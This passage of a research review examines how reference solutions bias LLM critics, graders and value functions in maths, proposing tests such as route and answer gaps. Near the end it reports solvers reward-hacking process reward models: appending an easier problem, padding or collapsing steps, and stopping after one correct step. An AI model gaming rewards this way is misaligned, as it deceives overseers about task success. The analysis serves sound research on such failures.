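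These gains could come with unfairly low marks for valid proofs that take another route. One of Ma and colleagues' marking schemes, for a problem about polynomials, awards two points for a pigeonhole argument (more objects than places, so two must share) and two for showing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero. A valid proof that uses neither would lose those four points unless the grader recognised an equivalent. With the scheme alone, o3 and GPT-5 were slightly too harsh, which is consistent with withholding marks for valid work that the scheme didn't list.

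On the other hand, giving graders a reference solution along with the marking scheme raised every grader's average mark, by between 0.31 and 0.82 points. If the graders had been penalising departures from the reference, their marks should have fallen. This is mildly reassuring, but a few proofs could lose many points without moving the average much. If 5% of proofs were valid alternatives and each lost three points, the average would fall by only 0.15.

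Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading without references, also gave too many points to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4, but was more reliable on those that deserved 5 or more. Its average error was 1.76 points on one set of olympiad solutions and 2.32 on another. Giving every solution the average mark would have produced smaller errors, of about 1.68 and 1.87. Their full grading procedure, which also creates a marking scheme from a matched reference, agreed better with the human marks.

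They also explain that a model may be able to solve the problem by one method but not by the student's, and then it can't tell how close an unfinished attempt is to working. A reference that uses another method wouldn't help much, so they look for one that resembles the student's attempt.

Some grading data is built in a way that rewards reference matching. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test solutions by taking correct reference solutions to six olympiad problems and inserting errors that matched particular deductions in the marking schemes. This gives them good control over the type and severity of each error. But in one of their two settings the grader sees the reference and the marking scheme, so it could find most errors by looking for lines that had changed. A set built this way contains nothing like solution B, so a grader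 could reject every unfamiliar step without lowering its score.

Their larger synthetic set has the same property, because the model that writes it may closely paraphrase the reference when a solution is meant to earn full marks. Training on this set improved agreement with experts, but a critic that sees the reference while training on similar data could learn to treat any departure from it as an error.

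### Value functions that see the answer

Reinforcement learning offers a more precise look at what a reference adds, through value functions. Let V be a value function's estimate of the expected reward for an unfinished solution. If the reward R is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, researchers measure the quality of the estimates by the explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R).

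It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two value functions while training a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Both received the same input as the solver, but one also received the reference answer and a solution. At the last token, the value function with the reference explained 0.97 of the variance, and the one without it explained 0.53. If half the solutions are right, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.09 and 0.34 in the estimated chance of success. Near the start of the solution, the two were almost identical.

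This is what we would expect if the value function were comparing answers. By the last token the solver has normally given its answer, and the reward depends only on whether that answer is right. A value function with the key can check the solver's answer against it, while one without the key has to work out or remember the correct answer. Near the start, the solver has not yet given an answer to compare.

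This explanation is only an interpretation, since Wei and colleagues report the pattern but don't explain it this way. A value function that compared steps with the reference solution would also improve as the solver wrote more steps. The gap between the two value functions grows over the course of the response, which fits both explanations. The measurements also come from a single training run.

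Better predictions made little difference to the solver's accuracy, perhaps because the reference helped most after the solver had already written most of its reasoning. Accuracy differed between the two value functions by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and at most 0.3 points on the average of five benchmarks.

In *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), extra information improved the value function's predictions on every task. The improvement was largest on Sudoku, where the solver filled in one cell per turn and the value function saw the solved grid. The authors point out that without the grid, the value function would have to solve much of the puzzle itself to know whether a move was compatible with a full solution. The extra information also improved the solver most on Sudoku. Because the puzzle has only one solution, matching moves against the solved grid is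 accurate at every turn, not just at the end.

A value function that matches the reference also does the solver less harm than a matching critic might. The solver's update for each token y is weighted by R − V. If V doesn't depend on which token the solver chooses next, its average contribution to the update is

V Σ_y π(y | h) ∇log π(y | h) = V ∇Σ_y π(y | h) = 0,

where h is the text so far, π(y | h) is the probability of token y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the solver's weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reference fixed in advance meets the condition, so when R is the full final reward, V changes only how noisy the updates are. SCRIT has no such protection, since the model learns to write the critiques themselves, including any objection based only on the reference.

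### Copying and leakage in self-distillation

A solver with a reference can also copy it. Qiu and Agarwal prompted models to understand the reference, avoid copying or paraphrasing it, and derive the answer independently. They then examined the models' correct solutions to hard MATH problems that the models had failed unaided. Of the improvements they confirmed, 33.3% closely reproduced the reference, 45.7% were self-contained, and 21.0% fell in between.

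A similar check on OpenThoughts, another collection of maths problems, found much less copying, with 10.0% of the improvements closely reproducing the reference and 87.5% self-contained. The difference is probably due to difficulty, because the models could sometimes solve the OpenThoughts problems in this part of the audit without help. If the same holds for critics, SCRIT's corrections are most likely to copy the reference on hard problems, where a sound diagnosis would be most valuable. However, Qiu and Agarwal studied solvers and did not look for copying in critiques.

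They also tested whether the reference shifts a model's probabilities towards better reasoning. Starting just before a known error, a student model wrote four short continuations. The researchers chose one using the student's own probabilities, or one whose probability the reference raised most relative to the student's, and measured how often it led to a right answer:

| Model size | Student's choice (%) | Choice using the reference (%) |
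|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| 4 billion | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited. The reference changed the probabilities, but the size of the change poorly predicted whether a solution was right. This fits Kara and Ersoy's finding that a reference can lower the probability of correct steps that are worded differently from its own.

Removing text copied from the reference may not be enough to teach a model to correct errors without the reference. Qiu and Agarwal trained two models on corrections written by a teacher that had the reference, using only corrections that were correct and self-contained. The trained models gave higher probability to similar corrections on new problems. But when they continued from an error without the reference, they recovered less often than models trained by ordinary self-distillation.

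The test had only 20 to 25 problems per model, and there was little room to improve because the models succeeded on 86–92% of attempts before training. Still, a critic could likewise get better at predicting good critiques without getting better at writing them.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, looked for open references to the hidden information. Their teacher had a private graph of the main steps in a solution. The researchers found tokens where the teacher and student disagreed strongly, kept the student's token, and had the teacher continue from there. They then counted phrases that suggested a correction, such as "an error", and phrases that explicitly mentioned the private graph:

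| Length of continuation (tokens) | Correction phrases | Mentions of the private graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 70 |
| 6 | 22 | 153 |
| 8 | 31 | 238 |
| 16 | 64 | 507 |

At 16 tokens, the teacher mentioned the graph about eight times as often as it signalled a correction. This ratio may exaggerate the problem, because mentions of the graph are easy to recognise, while a model can correct a mistake without announcing it. But the counts also miss any use of the graph that the teacher doesn't mention. They come from the places where the teacher and student disagreed most, so they are weak evidence about typical text. These places still matter a lot in training. In one set of measurements, the 1.15% of tokens with similarly strong disagreement accounted for 34% of the total difference between teacher and student.

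Du and colleagues found that students trained this way picked up some of this behaviour, writing phrases such as "the given solution" when they had only the question. A critic trained on SCRIT's data could likewise object that a step differs from "the reference" when there isn't one. To complete that objection, it would have to invent what the reference contained.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. When shown a full solution, the teacher solved 95.9% of 725 training problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 76.4%. The student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 66% to 56% after training, but that is only about three of the test's 30 problems. In Du and colleagues' later comparison, ordinary self-distillation with a solution left the score on the same test unchanged.

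## Testing for reference matching and reducing it

A test for reference matching needs solutions whose final answer doesn't settle the verdict, as 53 does for solution A. Solution C to the counting problem reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel:

1. 100 ÷ 3 is about 33.3, so there are 34 multiples of 3.
2. 100 ÷ 5 is 20, so there are 20 multiples of 5.
3. 100 ÷ 15 is about 6.7, so there are 7 multiples of 15.
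4. 34 + 20 − 7 = 47.

The student rounds up instead of down. Step 1 counts one number too many and step 3 subtracts one too many, so the total is right by luck. For the integers from 1 to 98, the same method gives 46 instead of 45.

Solution B, which counts in blocks of 15, has the same answer and no errors. Using both solutions separates three kinds of critic:

| How the critic decides | Solution B (valid) | Solution C (errors cancel) |
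|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| Matches the route | Rejects | Rejects at step 1 |
| Judges each step | Accepts | Rejects at step 1 |

Neither solution is enough by itself. A critic that approves everything gets B right, and one that rejects everything gets C right.

### Measuring route matching

A single problem proves little, so a team would need many solutions like B and many like C. For the first group, it could use this procedure:

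1. Collect at least 20 right-answer solutions to each problem and group them by method.
2. Pick one solution that uses the most common method, and one whose method appears in at most a tenth of the solutions.
3. Have people check every step, and drop the pair if either solution contains an error.
4. Give the critic each solution without a reference and record whether it rejects it.

The useful number is the difference between two rejection rates:

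route gap = (share of unusual solutions rejected) − (share of usual solutions rejected).

A critic that rejects 30% of the unusual solutions and 28% of the usual ones is too harsh, but it does little matching of routes to the reference. If it rejects 30% of the unusual solutions but only 5% of the usual ones, it probably is matching routes. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the gap. The unusual solution may still be longer or use harder mathematics, so it would help to choose pairs of similar length.

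Lee and colleagues' 469 problems with at least three working approaches would be a good starting point. The human checking would take the most work, and it isn't perfectly reliable. When more than one of Ma and colleagues' experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. A team would therefore want at least two people to check each solution.

### Measuring answer matching

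For solutions like C, the comparison is with flawed solutions that end in a wrong answer:

answer gap = (share of flawed wrong-answer solutions rejected) − (share of flawed right-answer solutions rejected).

Under two assumptions, the answer gap equals the share of cases in which the critic only compares final answers instead of checking the steps. The first is that it always has the right answer to compare with. The second is that when it checks the steps, it catches the same share of errors whatever the final answer is. If it only compares answers in a share m of cases and catches a share j of errors in the rest, it rejects m + (1 − m)j of flawed solutions with wrong answers and (1 − m)j of those with right answers, a difference of m. If these rejection rates are 85% and 50%, the critic only compares answers in 35% of cases and catches about 77% of errors when it checks the steps.

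ProcessBench already contains the solutions needed for this test. Of its flawed solutions, 521 reach the right answer and 1,700 reach a wrong one. If the critic's rates on the two groups are near 50%, that is enough to measure the gap between them to within about five percentage points. Flawed solutions with right answers are more common in the harder subsets, so a team should compare the two rates within each subset.

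The second assumption is weaker because an error that leaves the answer unchanged may also be smaller or harder to spot, which would create a gap even for a critic that checks every step. Paired solutions would control for this. For example, solution C could be paired with a version in which the student rounds 6.7 down to 6 and gets 34 + 20 − 6 = 48. Both solutions have the same first error, in the same words, so a critic that judges steps should reject both at step 1. Writing such pairs means inserting errors by hand or with a model, which is less of a problem in a test than in training data.

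Even then, a critic may reread the steps because the final answer looks strange, which is a sensible way to check work. Cutting both solutions off before their last step would remove the final answer. If the gap then disappears, the final answer was causing it.

The test should also record which step the critic names. Rejecting solution C because "the student should list the multiples" is no better than approving it. SCRIT's requirement that the correction reach the right answer doesn't help here, because solution C already ends in the right answer, 47.

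### Changing the reference

The two gaps can reveal matching in a trained critic that has no reference. For a contrastive critic or a grader, a team can test the reference's influence directly by changing it while keeping the student solution the same. With solution B, the critic might see:

- no reference
- a correct reference that also counts in blocks
- a correct reference that uses subtraction
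- a false reference, such as 33 + 20 − 7 = 46
- a reference for an unrelated problem.

A critic that judges the steps themselves accepts solution B whichever reference it is given. If the verdict changes between the two correct references, the critic is checking whether B follows the reference's route. If it changes with the false one, the critic relies more on the reference than on its own reading of the steps. Verdicts can vary between identical runs, so each condition needs at least two runs to show how much of the change is noise. The prompt should also warn that the reference may be wrong, since otherwise a critic that defers to the false reference may only be following instructions.

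The results without a reference are the baseline. An unrelated reference can itself make a judge perform worse, as it did for Xiang and colleagues' small judge.

The best time to run this test on SCRIT would be before training. If critiques based on two correct references disagree by more than the usual noise, the extra disagreement comes from the choice of reference, and the trained critic will never be given a reference. Solutions with a lot of this extra disagreement are good candidates for removal.

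A finer version of the test uses probabilities instead of verdicts. Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, apply it to solvers with a score they take from earlier work. For a fixed piece of text y, a problem x, the student's writing so far h and a reference R, the score is

b(y) = (1/|y|) [log π(y | x, h, R) − log π(y | x, h)],

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. It measures how much the reference raises the probability of an average token. They calculate it once with y as the reference itself and once with y as a different correct solution. The bigger the difference, the more the model favours the particular solution it has seen.

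For a critic, y could be a good critique of solution B. If a block reference raises the probability of y and a subtraction reference lowers it, the critic depends on the reference's route, even if its verdict stays the same.

### Judges that ignore the reference

A judge can also fail by paying too little attention to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen models on short factual questions from four datasets. Each question had two possible references, the original answer and a false replacement, and two sentence-length responses, one agreeing with each reference. This gave four combinations of reference and response. The correct verdict depended only on whether the response agreed with the supplied reference, even when that reference was false.

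They chose replacements in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a wrong answer that made sense, such as a different goalkeeper. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Random: original | Random: swapped | Plausible: original | Plausible: swapped |
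|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

A judge that ignored the reference and knew every answer would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones. Llama scored 36.2% with the swapped references, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it mostly relied on what it already knew. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference.

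The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the failure. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to know well, and larger when the false reference named a famous person. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on randomly swapped SciQ questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

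This is the opposite of reference matching, and it would often be better behaviour for a critic, which shouldn't accept a false reference just because the instructions say so. The plausible swaps are therefore more worrying for SCRIT than the random ones. Wrong references in SCRIT's data are mistakes a model made, so they usually look reasonable. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with plausible false references in 69.1% of its SciQ verdicts and in 86% to 96% of those on the other three datasets.

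Ignoring references can still do harm when the reference is right. If a critic confidently judges that 33 + 20 needs no subtraction, a correct reference helps only if it can change that judgment. A good critic should do better with a correct reference than with none, and no worse with a false one. The study covers only short factual answers, so the rates for critics of mathematical solutions may be very different.

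### Problems the critic can and cannot solve

A trained critic may use its own answer as a reference, and changing the prompt won't reveal this. A team can instead compare problems by whether the critic can solve them:

1. Have the critic solve each problem eight times without seeing a student solution.
2. Keep the problems it solves at least seven times, and those it solves at most once.
3. For each problem it can't solve, note its most common wrong answer.
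4. Compare its verdicts on valid solutions, on flawed solutions that share its wrong answer, and on flawed solutions with some other answer.

*Do Before You Judge* used a similar split, with four groups based on whether the judge's own answer was right and whether the answer under review was right. When those judges used their own answers as references, their accuracy depended mainly on those answers. If a trained critic shows the same pattern, it is probably using its own answers in a similar way, even without instructions to do so.

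On problems it can't solve, a critic that compares a solution's answer with its own approves solutions that share its mistake and rejects valid ones. This pattern is better evidence of answer comparison than a lower score on those problems, which could also occur because their steps are harder to judge.

Rejecting the valid steps is better evidence of matching than approving the shared mistakes. A critic that checks each step may still miss an error that it tends to make, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. But there is no reason for it to reject valid steps more often when they lead to an unexpected answer, unless that answer affects its judgement.

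### Remedies and where researchers tested them

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from graders that work from a prompt, or from solvers:

| Remedy | Tested on | What the test compared |
|---|---|---|
| Several references | Prompted graders | The closest reference with none |
| Instructions that allow other methods | Prompted graders | Whole prompts with each other |
| Structured guidance | Solvers | Guidance with a full solution |
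| Masked references | Solvers | Several masked copies with a full solution |
| Correct-correct pairs with different methods | Trained critics use random pairs | Only the share of right solutions |

### Several references

Mahdavi and colleagues' grader improved slightly when it had the reference closest to each student's method. It improved much more when it also had a marking scheme based on that reference, as these average errors (in points out of 7) show:

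| Grader | Shortlist problems | MathArena problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Closest reference | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Closest reference and basic scheme | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Closest reference and milestone scheme | 1.20 | 1.26 |

The milestone scheme gives marks for proving the reference's intermediate statements or equivalent ones. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a milestone need not depend on a particular solution. A milestone for the counting problem might be "every qualifying integer counts exactly once", which solution B satisfies without subtracting anything. Averaging several runs of the grader without a reference did not give consistent gains, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

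These average errors don't show how the grader treats valid solutions that use unusual methods. For SCRIT, the closest test would be to show the contrastive critic two references that use different methods. A critic given both subtraction and blocks should be less likely to treat either as the only way to solve the problem, although the student might still use a third method.

### Instructions that allow other methods

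The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the grader's prompt. *QED-Nano*'s grader prompt describes the reference as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that the reference shows how much a proof must establish, but the proof can establish it in another way. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has a similar prompt, in which the marking scheme is advisory and proofs need not use the same lemmas or order of steps. The proof-grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tells the grader to follow the scheme but to give credit for equivalent steps in another valid method.

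These prompts show that many researchers expect the problem, but there is little evidence that the wording solves it. *QED-Nano* compared five grading prompts on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems. It subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing the model's marks with the human ones, to ignore differences in overall harshness. A strict prompt had the lowest error, at 1.21 points. A more flexible version of it scored 1.43, and the other three ranged from 1.36 to 1.57.

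Only the strict prompt contains the phrase about sufficiency, but it also includes an instruction to deduct marks automatically when a proof leaves out a step in the marking scheme. That instruction works against the phrase, so the comparison can't isolate the phrase's effect.

The team then tested whether the grader needed a reference as well as the marking scheme. Adding one increased the error by 0.02 to 0.08 points in all three settings. This test compared the grader with Gemini 3 Pro instead of people, so the small differences may reflect that model's preferences. The team left the reference out of the final grader, so the phrase about sufficiency now describes a reference that the grader is not given.

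Rejecting unusual methods may still do harm despite the strict prompt's success, because the average error can be low even when a few proofs are marked harshly. A team could detect these harsh marks by measuring the route gap for the same prompt with and without the phrase.

### Structured guidance and masked references

Two remedies change the extra information that the teacher gets when a solver trains by on-policy self-distillation.

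Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, replace the reference solution with a description of how to solve the problem. A larger model extracts this description from the reference before training. It lists the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of steps, with the conditions and result of each step, and it leaves out the final answer. They call the method PS-OPSD. For the counting problem, the description might be:

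- Starting facts: the integers from 1 to 100.
- Goal: the number divisible by 3 or 5.
- Constraint: each integer counts once.
- Steps: count the multiples of each number, add the counts, then subtract the overlap because the two groups share some integers.

A contrastive critic given this description couldn't compare answers, because the description doesn't include 47. The constraint would help the critic judge solution B. But the steps still describe subtraction, so the critic could match a solution's method to the reference's as easily as before.

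Liu and colleagues keep the reference but hide parts of it. They split it at punctuation marks, hide each part at random, and repeat this to get K different masked copies. The solver learns from the average of the teacher's predictions,

p̂ = (1/K) Σ_k p_k,

where p_k is the teacher's prediction with copy k. This approximates the average over references that a model without one can learn at best, but it needs only one solution per problem.

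The average is noisy when K is small, so they also weight each token's training signal by

w = min{1, (S + λB) / (S + V + ε)}.

Here S measures how far the student's prediction is from the average, and V estimates the error from using only K copies. B is positive when the student and a teacher with the full reference differ from the average in a similar direction. λ sets the weight of B, ε is a small constant, and negative estimates of S and B are set to zero. If S is 0.08, V is 0.02 and B is zero, the solver learns about 80% of the correction. If B is positive, it learns more, because the correction moves the student away from a preference that the full reference would reinforce. The method also adjusts how often it hides each part, based on how strongly that part affects the teacher.

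Their probability test supports the idea. Using one masked copy barely reduced the teacher's preference for the solution it had seen, but averaging over several gave much more support to a different correct solution.

The table gives each method's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. AVSD is an earlier method that combines teachers that are given a full solution, part of one, or only the answer.

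| Experiment and training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao: untrained | 36.7 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| Zhao: full solution | 41.1 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Zhao: AVSD | 39.0 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Zhao: structured guidance | 43.1 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Liu: untrained | 37.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| Liu: full solution | 41.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| Liu: AVSD | 44.7 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Liu: masked references | 46.4 | 67.7 | 73.2 |

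Structured guidance beat the full solution by 1.8 to 2.6 points, and masked references beat it by 4.3 to 5.2. These gains aren't comparable, because the two papers report different results for the same method, AVSD. With the smallest model, AVSD did worse than the full solution in Zhao and colleagues' tests but better in Liu and colleagues', and its scores with the largest model differ by almost 8 points between the papers. Differences in how the teams trained and tested their models evidently affect scores more than either remedy does.

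Each comparison also has weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues ran every trained method three times, and for the smallest model the results with structured guidance varied between runs by about as much as the gain. They also used the test scores to pick the best checkpoint for each set of problems. But their controls with guidance from another problem and with scrambled steps suggest that the content of the guidance matters, not just its format. Liu and colleagues' main comparison changes the masking and the weighting together, so we can't tell from it how much masking alone contributes.

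These results are for solvers, which don't have to accept anyone else's method. To try masking in SCRIT, a team could write several critiques of each student solution, each with a differently masked reference, and train on all of them, so that the training loss averages over the masks. But masking wouldn't reliably hide the answer. If each copy has a 50% chance of hiding the last line, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four copies will show it, and critiques based on that copy can still compare answers. It would be simpler to remove the answer from every copy, along with any earlier line that states it.

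### Correct-correct pairs with different methods

The references in SCRIT's correct-correct pairs are chosen at random, so the two solutions in some pairs use different methods. Tang and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the data but not how often the methods differed, so their results can't show whether these pairs reduce route matching.

A team could run the experiment fairly cheaply by training three critics on 10,000 examples each. The references would use the student's method for the first critic, a different method for the second, and a randomly chosen method for the third. If practice with unfamiliar methods helps, the second critic should have the smallest route gap. Error-identification F1 alone would probably be too noisy to show the difference.

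References that use a different method could also make the contrastive critic wrongly reject more valid solutions, because they are less useful for checking individual steps. Some of those critiques would pass SCRIT's filter with a correction copied from the reference. The team should therefore discard any critique that rejects a solution that people or several independent checks have found valid.

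More pairs of this kind could also make answer matching worse, because their final answers always agree. To counter this, the data would also need solutions like C, with the first wrong step labeled. A model could search the right-answer solutions for errors, and people could check a sample of what it finds. Real errors would be better than invented ones, since SCRIT's critic did badly when trained on errors a model had inserted.

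## Judging problems that have no reference solution

Better references and better pairs don't help with a problem that nobody has solved. Tang and colleagues present SCRIT as a form of scalable oversight, but the work that most needs oversight, such as a claimed proof of an open conjecture, often has no known solution to check it against.

### Improvement without outside supervision

In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues call the method "genuine self-evolution". The model learns from its own critiques, and they propose this as a way to improve the most capable models, which have no stronger supervisor.

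But the cycle starts with outside help. A specialised maths model and a reward model produced the answer keys, and seven other models wrote all the references. Five of those seven have 7 billion parameters or fewer, which means that many of the references come from much smaller models. They are usable only because the answer keys show which ones are probably right. A model already the best in every subject would have no specialist to supply those keys. Training a second critic with keys and references taken only from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own solutions would show how much the outside help matters.

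In the revised version, Tang and colleagues limit the method to subjects with verifiable solutions. They also reply that it needs reference solutions but no correct critiques, so they consider it scalable oversight. This is a fair point about labour, because one reference can serve every student solution to a problem, while each student solution would need its own expert critique. But it doesn't help with unsolved problems, because a reference exists only if someone has already solved the problem and has some reason to trust the solution.

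SCRIT can therefore contribute to oversight of unsolved problems only if what the critic learns from solved ones carries over.

### What would have to transfer

The critic would have to work without a reference solution and on harder problems than it trained on. Tang and colleagues tested their trained critic without references, but only on problems with known answers, which tend to be short and well posed.

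SCRIT also has less training data for harder problems, because it needs at least one correct solution to each problem and its filter rejects most critiques on olympiad problems. The critic improved on both olympiad-level test sets, but its training data included olympiad problems, so the improvement doesn't show transfer from easier problems.

Two of the smaller experiments come closer. Training on 10,000 critiques of GSM8K and MATH problems raised average F1 by 1.0 point over the untrained model, on test sets that include olympiad problems. Choosing the problems with the fewest different answers raised it by 4.5 points. Both averages also include easy test problems, and Tang and colleagues don't report the hard ones separately. The evidence for transfer from maths to science is also weak, because nearly all of that gain came from one test set.

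Work on strong models that learn from weaker supervisors gives some reason for caution about transfer in general. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yang and others that such models behaved well on prompts the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it didn't. A critic could similarly pass every test that people can mark and fail on the rest.

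A team could measure easy-to-hard transfer by training one critic only on problems that most models solve and another on the full range, then testing both on hard solutions with human-marked errors. The share of the gain that transfers is

(F_easy − F_0) / (F_full − F_0),

where F_0 is the untrained model's F1. If the scores were 20 before training, 24 after easy problems and 28 after the full range, half the gain would transfer.

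### Reward models trained without answers

Some methods don't use reference solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues train their unsupervised process reward model, uPRM, only on solutions from PRM800K, with the human labels removed. Both uPRM and the language model whose judgements it learns from are versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The earlier training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct presumably included many maths problems with answers, so "unsupervised" describes only the last stage of training.

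*ScalePRM* also needs no answers, since it relies on a majority vote over a verifier's repeated judgements.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs no step labels, but it still requires knowing whether the final answer is correct. It labels every step correct if the final answer is correct, and incorrect otherwise. This would label solution A's two correct counts incorrect, and every step of solution C correct even though C contains errors that cancel. To reduce the effect of such mislabelling, FreePRM lets the model put some of its probability on a neutral "buffer" option for every step except the last.

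The table gives F1 on ProcessBench under standard scoring, which is not comparable with SCRIT's altered scoring:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, scoring each solution alone | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, majority vote of written critiques | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| FreePRM | 74.2 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 |
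| ScalePRM | 72.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

uPRM trained on solutions to MATH problems, yet it gained most on the two harder sets, by about 13 points each. This is better evidence of easy-to-hard transfer than SCRIT's experiments provide, although the low starting scores left more room for improvement. But uPRM is still slightly worse than its own base model when that model writes critiques and takes a vote. It also rejects 52% of the sound solutions in Omni-MATH. Its advantage is cost, since it scores a solution in one pass without writing anything.

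Gadetsky and colleagues accept that uPRM may be worse than supervised models at locating errors, but argue that it is just as useful in practice. When uPRM chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.0–60.8% for supervised reward models. But some of those supervised models score below 30 on ProcessBench and one scores 56.5, so this test hardly distinguishes models that are good at locating errors from those that are bad at it.

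ScalePRM's results are stronger, but its main verifier, Qwen3-32B, is larger and newer than the model that learns from it. A test with a 14-billion-parameter verifier, the same size as the trained model, is more relevant to oversight without a stronger supervisor. In that test, voting raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. The ScalePRM team also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single judgement.

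Training on judgements from a verifier that had the correct answer worked slightly less well than training on votes over 16 judgements made without it. *ScalePRM* attributes the difference to answer matching, saying that the verifier with the answer approved flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejected sound ones when it was wrong. The comparison can't establish this, or directly support the worry about SCRIT, because the verifier with the answer judged each solution only once. With one judgement each, having the answer helped by 2.5 points. A fairer comparison would use 16 judgements both with and without the answer.

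Either way, voting strengthens a verifier's habitual mistakes, just as requiring several critiques to agree would in SCRIT.

### Solvers that exploit the reward

These reward models face a harder test when a solver trains on their scores, because the solver will find whatever they wrongly reward.

ScalePRM did well in this test after the team fixed several problems. The solver averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% when an answer key supplied the reward. The gap was similar, at 3.7 points, when scores were averaged over 16 attempts per problem. However, the reward model had learned from the 32-billion-parameter verifier, so the solver benefited indirectly from a stronger model as well as from step-by-step checking.

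Before the fixes, the solver found several ways to earn rewards without solving the problem:

- It attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended one and gave full marks, while accuracy on two test sets fell to nearly zero.
- When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, it broke simple arithmetic into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39.
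- When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into a single step.

The second exploit follows from the formula for the reward,

R = 0.4(k/n) + 0.6y,

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution. Solution A has two correct steps out of three, so it earns 0.27 even if the reward model rejects it. Adding 17 trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.38.

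To stop the first exploit, the team required exactly one answer with nothing after it. They also tried rewarding the solver directly for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After 150 training steps, the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

uPRM's solvers found a different exploit. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to write a single correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it set up the two cases and went no further, for a reward of 0.99. For the counting problem, the equivalent would be "There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100." Every step is correct, but there is no answer. Gadetsky and colleagues base the reward roughly on the lowest-scoring step, so each further step can only lower it.

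A reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels failed sooner and more completely, by giving high scores to empty responses, so human supervision during training does not guarantee protection against exploits. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model the same way but on uPRM's labels, the solver put a full solution into one long step instead of writing empty responses. This suggests that the labels affected the type of exploit more than the training method did.

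Both teams could confirm these failures because their test problems had answers. On problems without answers, people could still notice an empty or unfinished response by reading it. A wrong step that the verifier usually approves would be much harder to notice, because the solution would look complete and the reward would be high.

### Advice from a weaker critic

Jin and colleagues ask less of the critic. A weak model suggests how to revise a stronger model's answer, for example by checking a missing condition, and the stronger model writes a new answer. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

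They tested this with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic and a 14-billion-parameter solver on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions. They also tried reusing one piece of advice for every answer to a question. Where possible, they chose advice that had fixed a wrong answer or advice that had spoiled a right one. The table gives the percentage of questions with a right answer on the first attempt and in any of 16 attempts:

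| Advice | GPQA, first | GPQA, any of 16 | IFEval, first | IFEval, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| New advice for each answer | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| Advice that had fixed an answer | 51.5 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| Advice that had spoiled an answer | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

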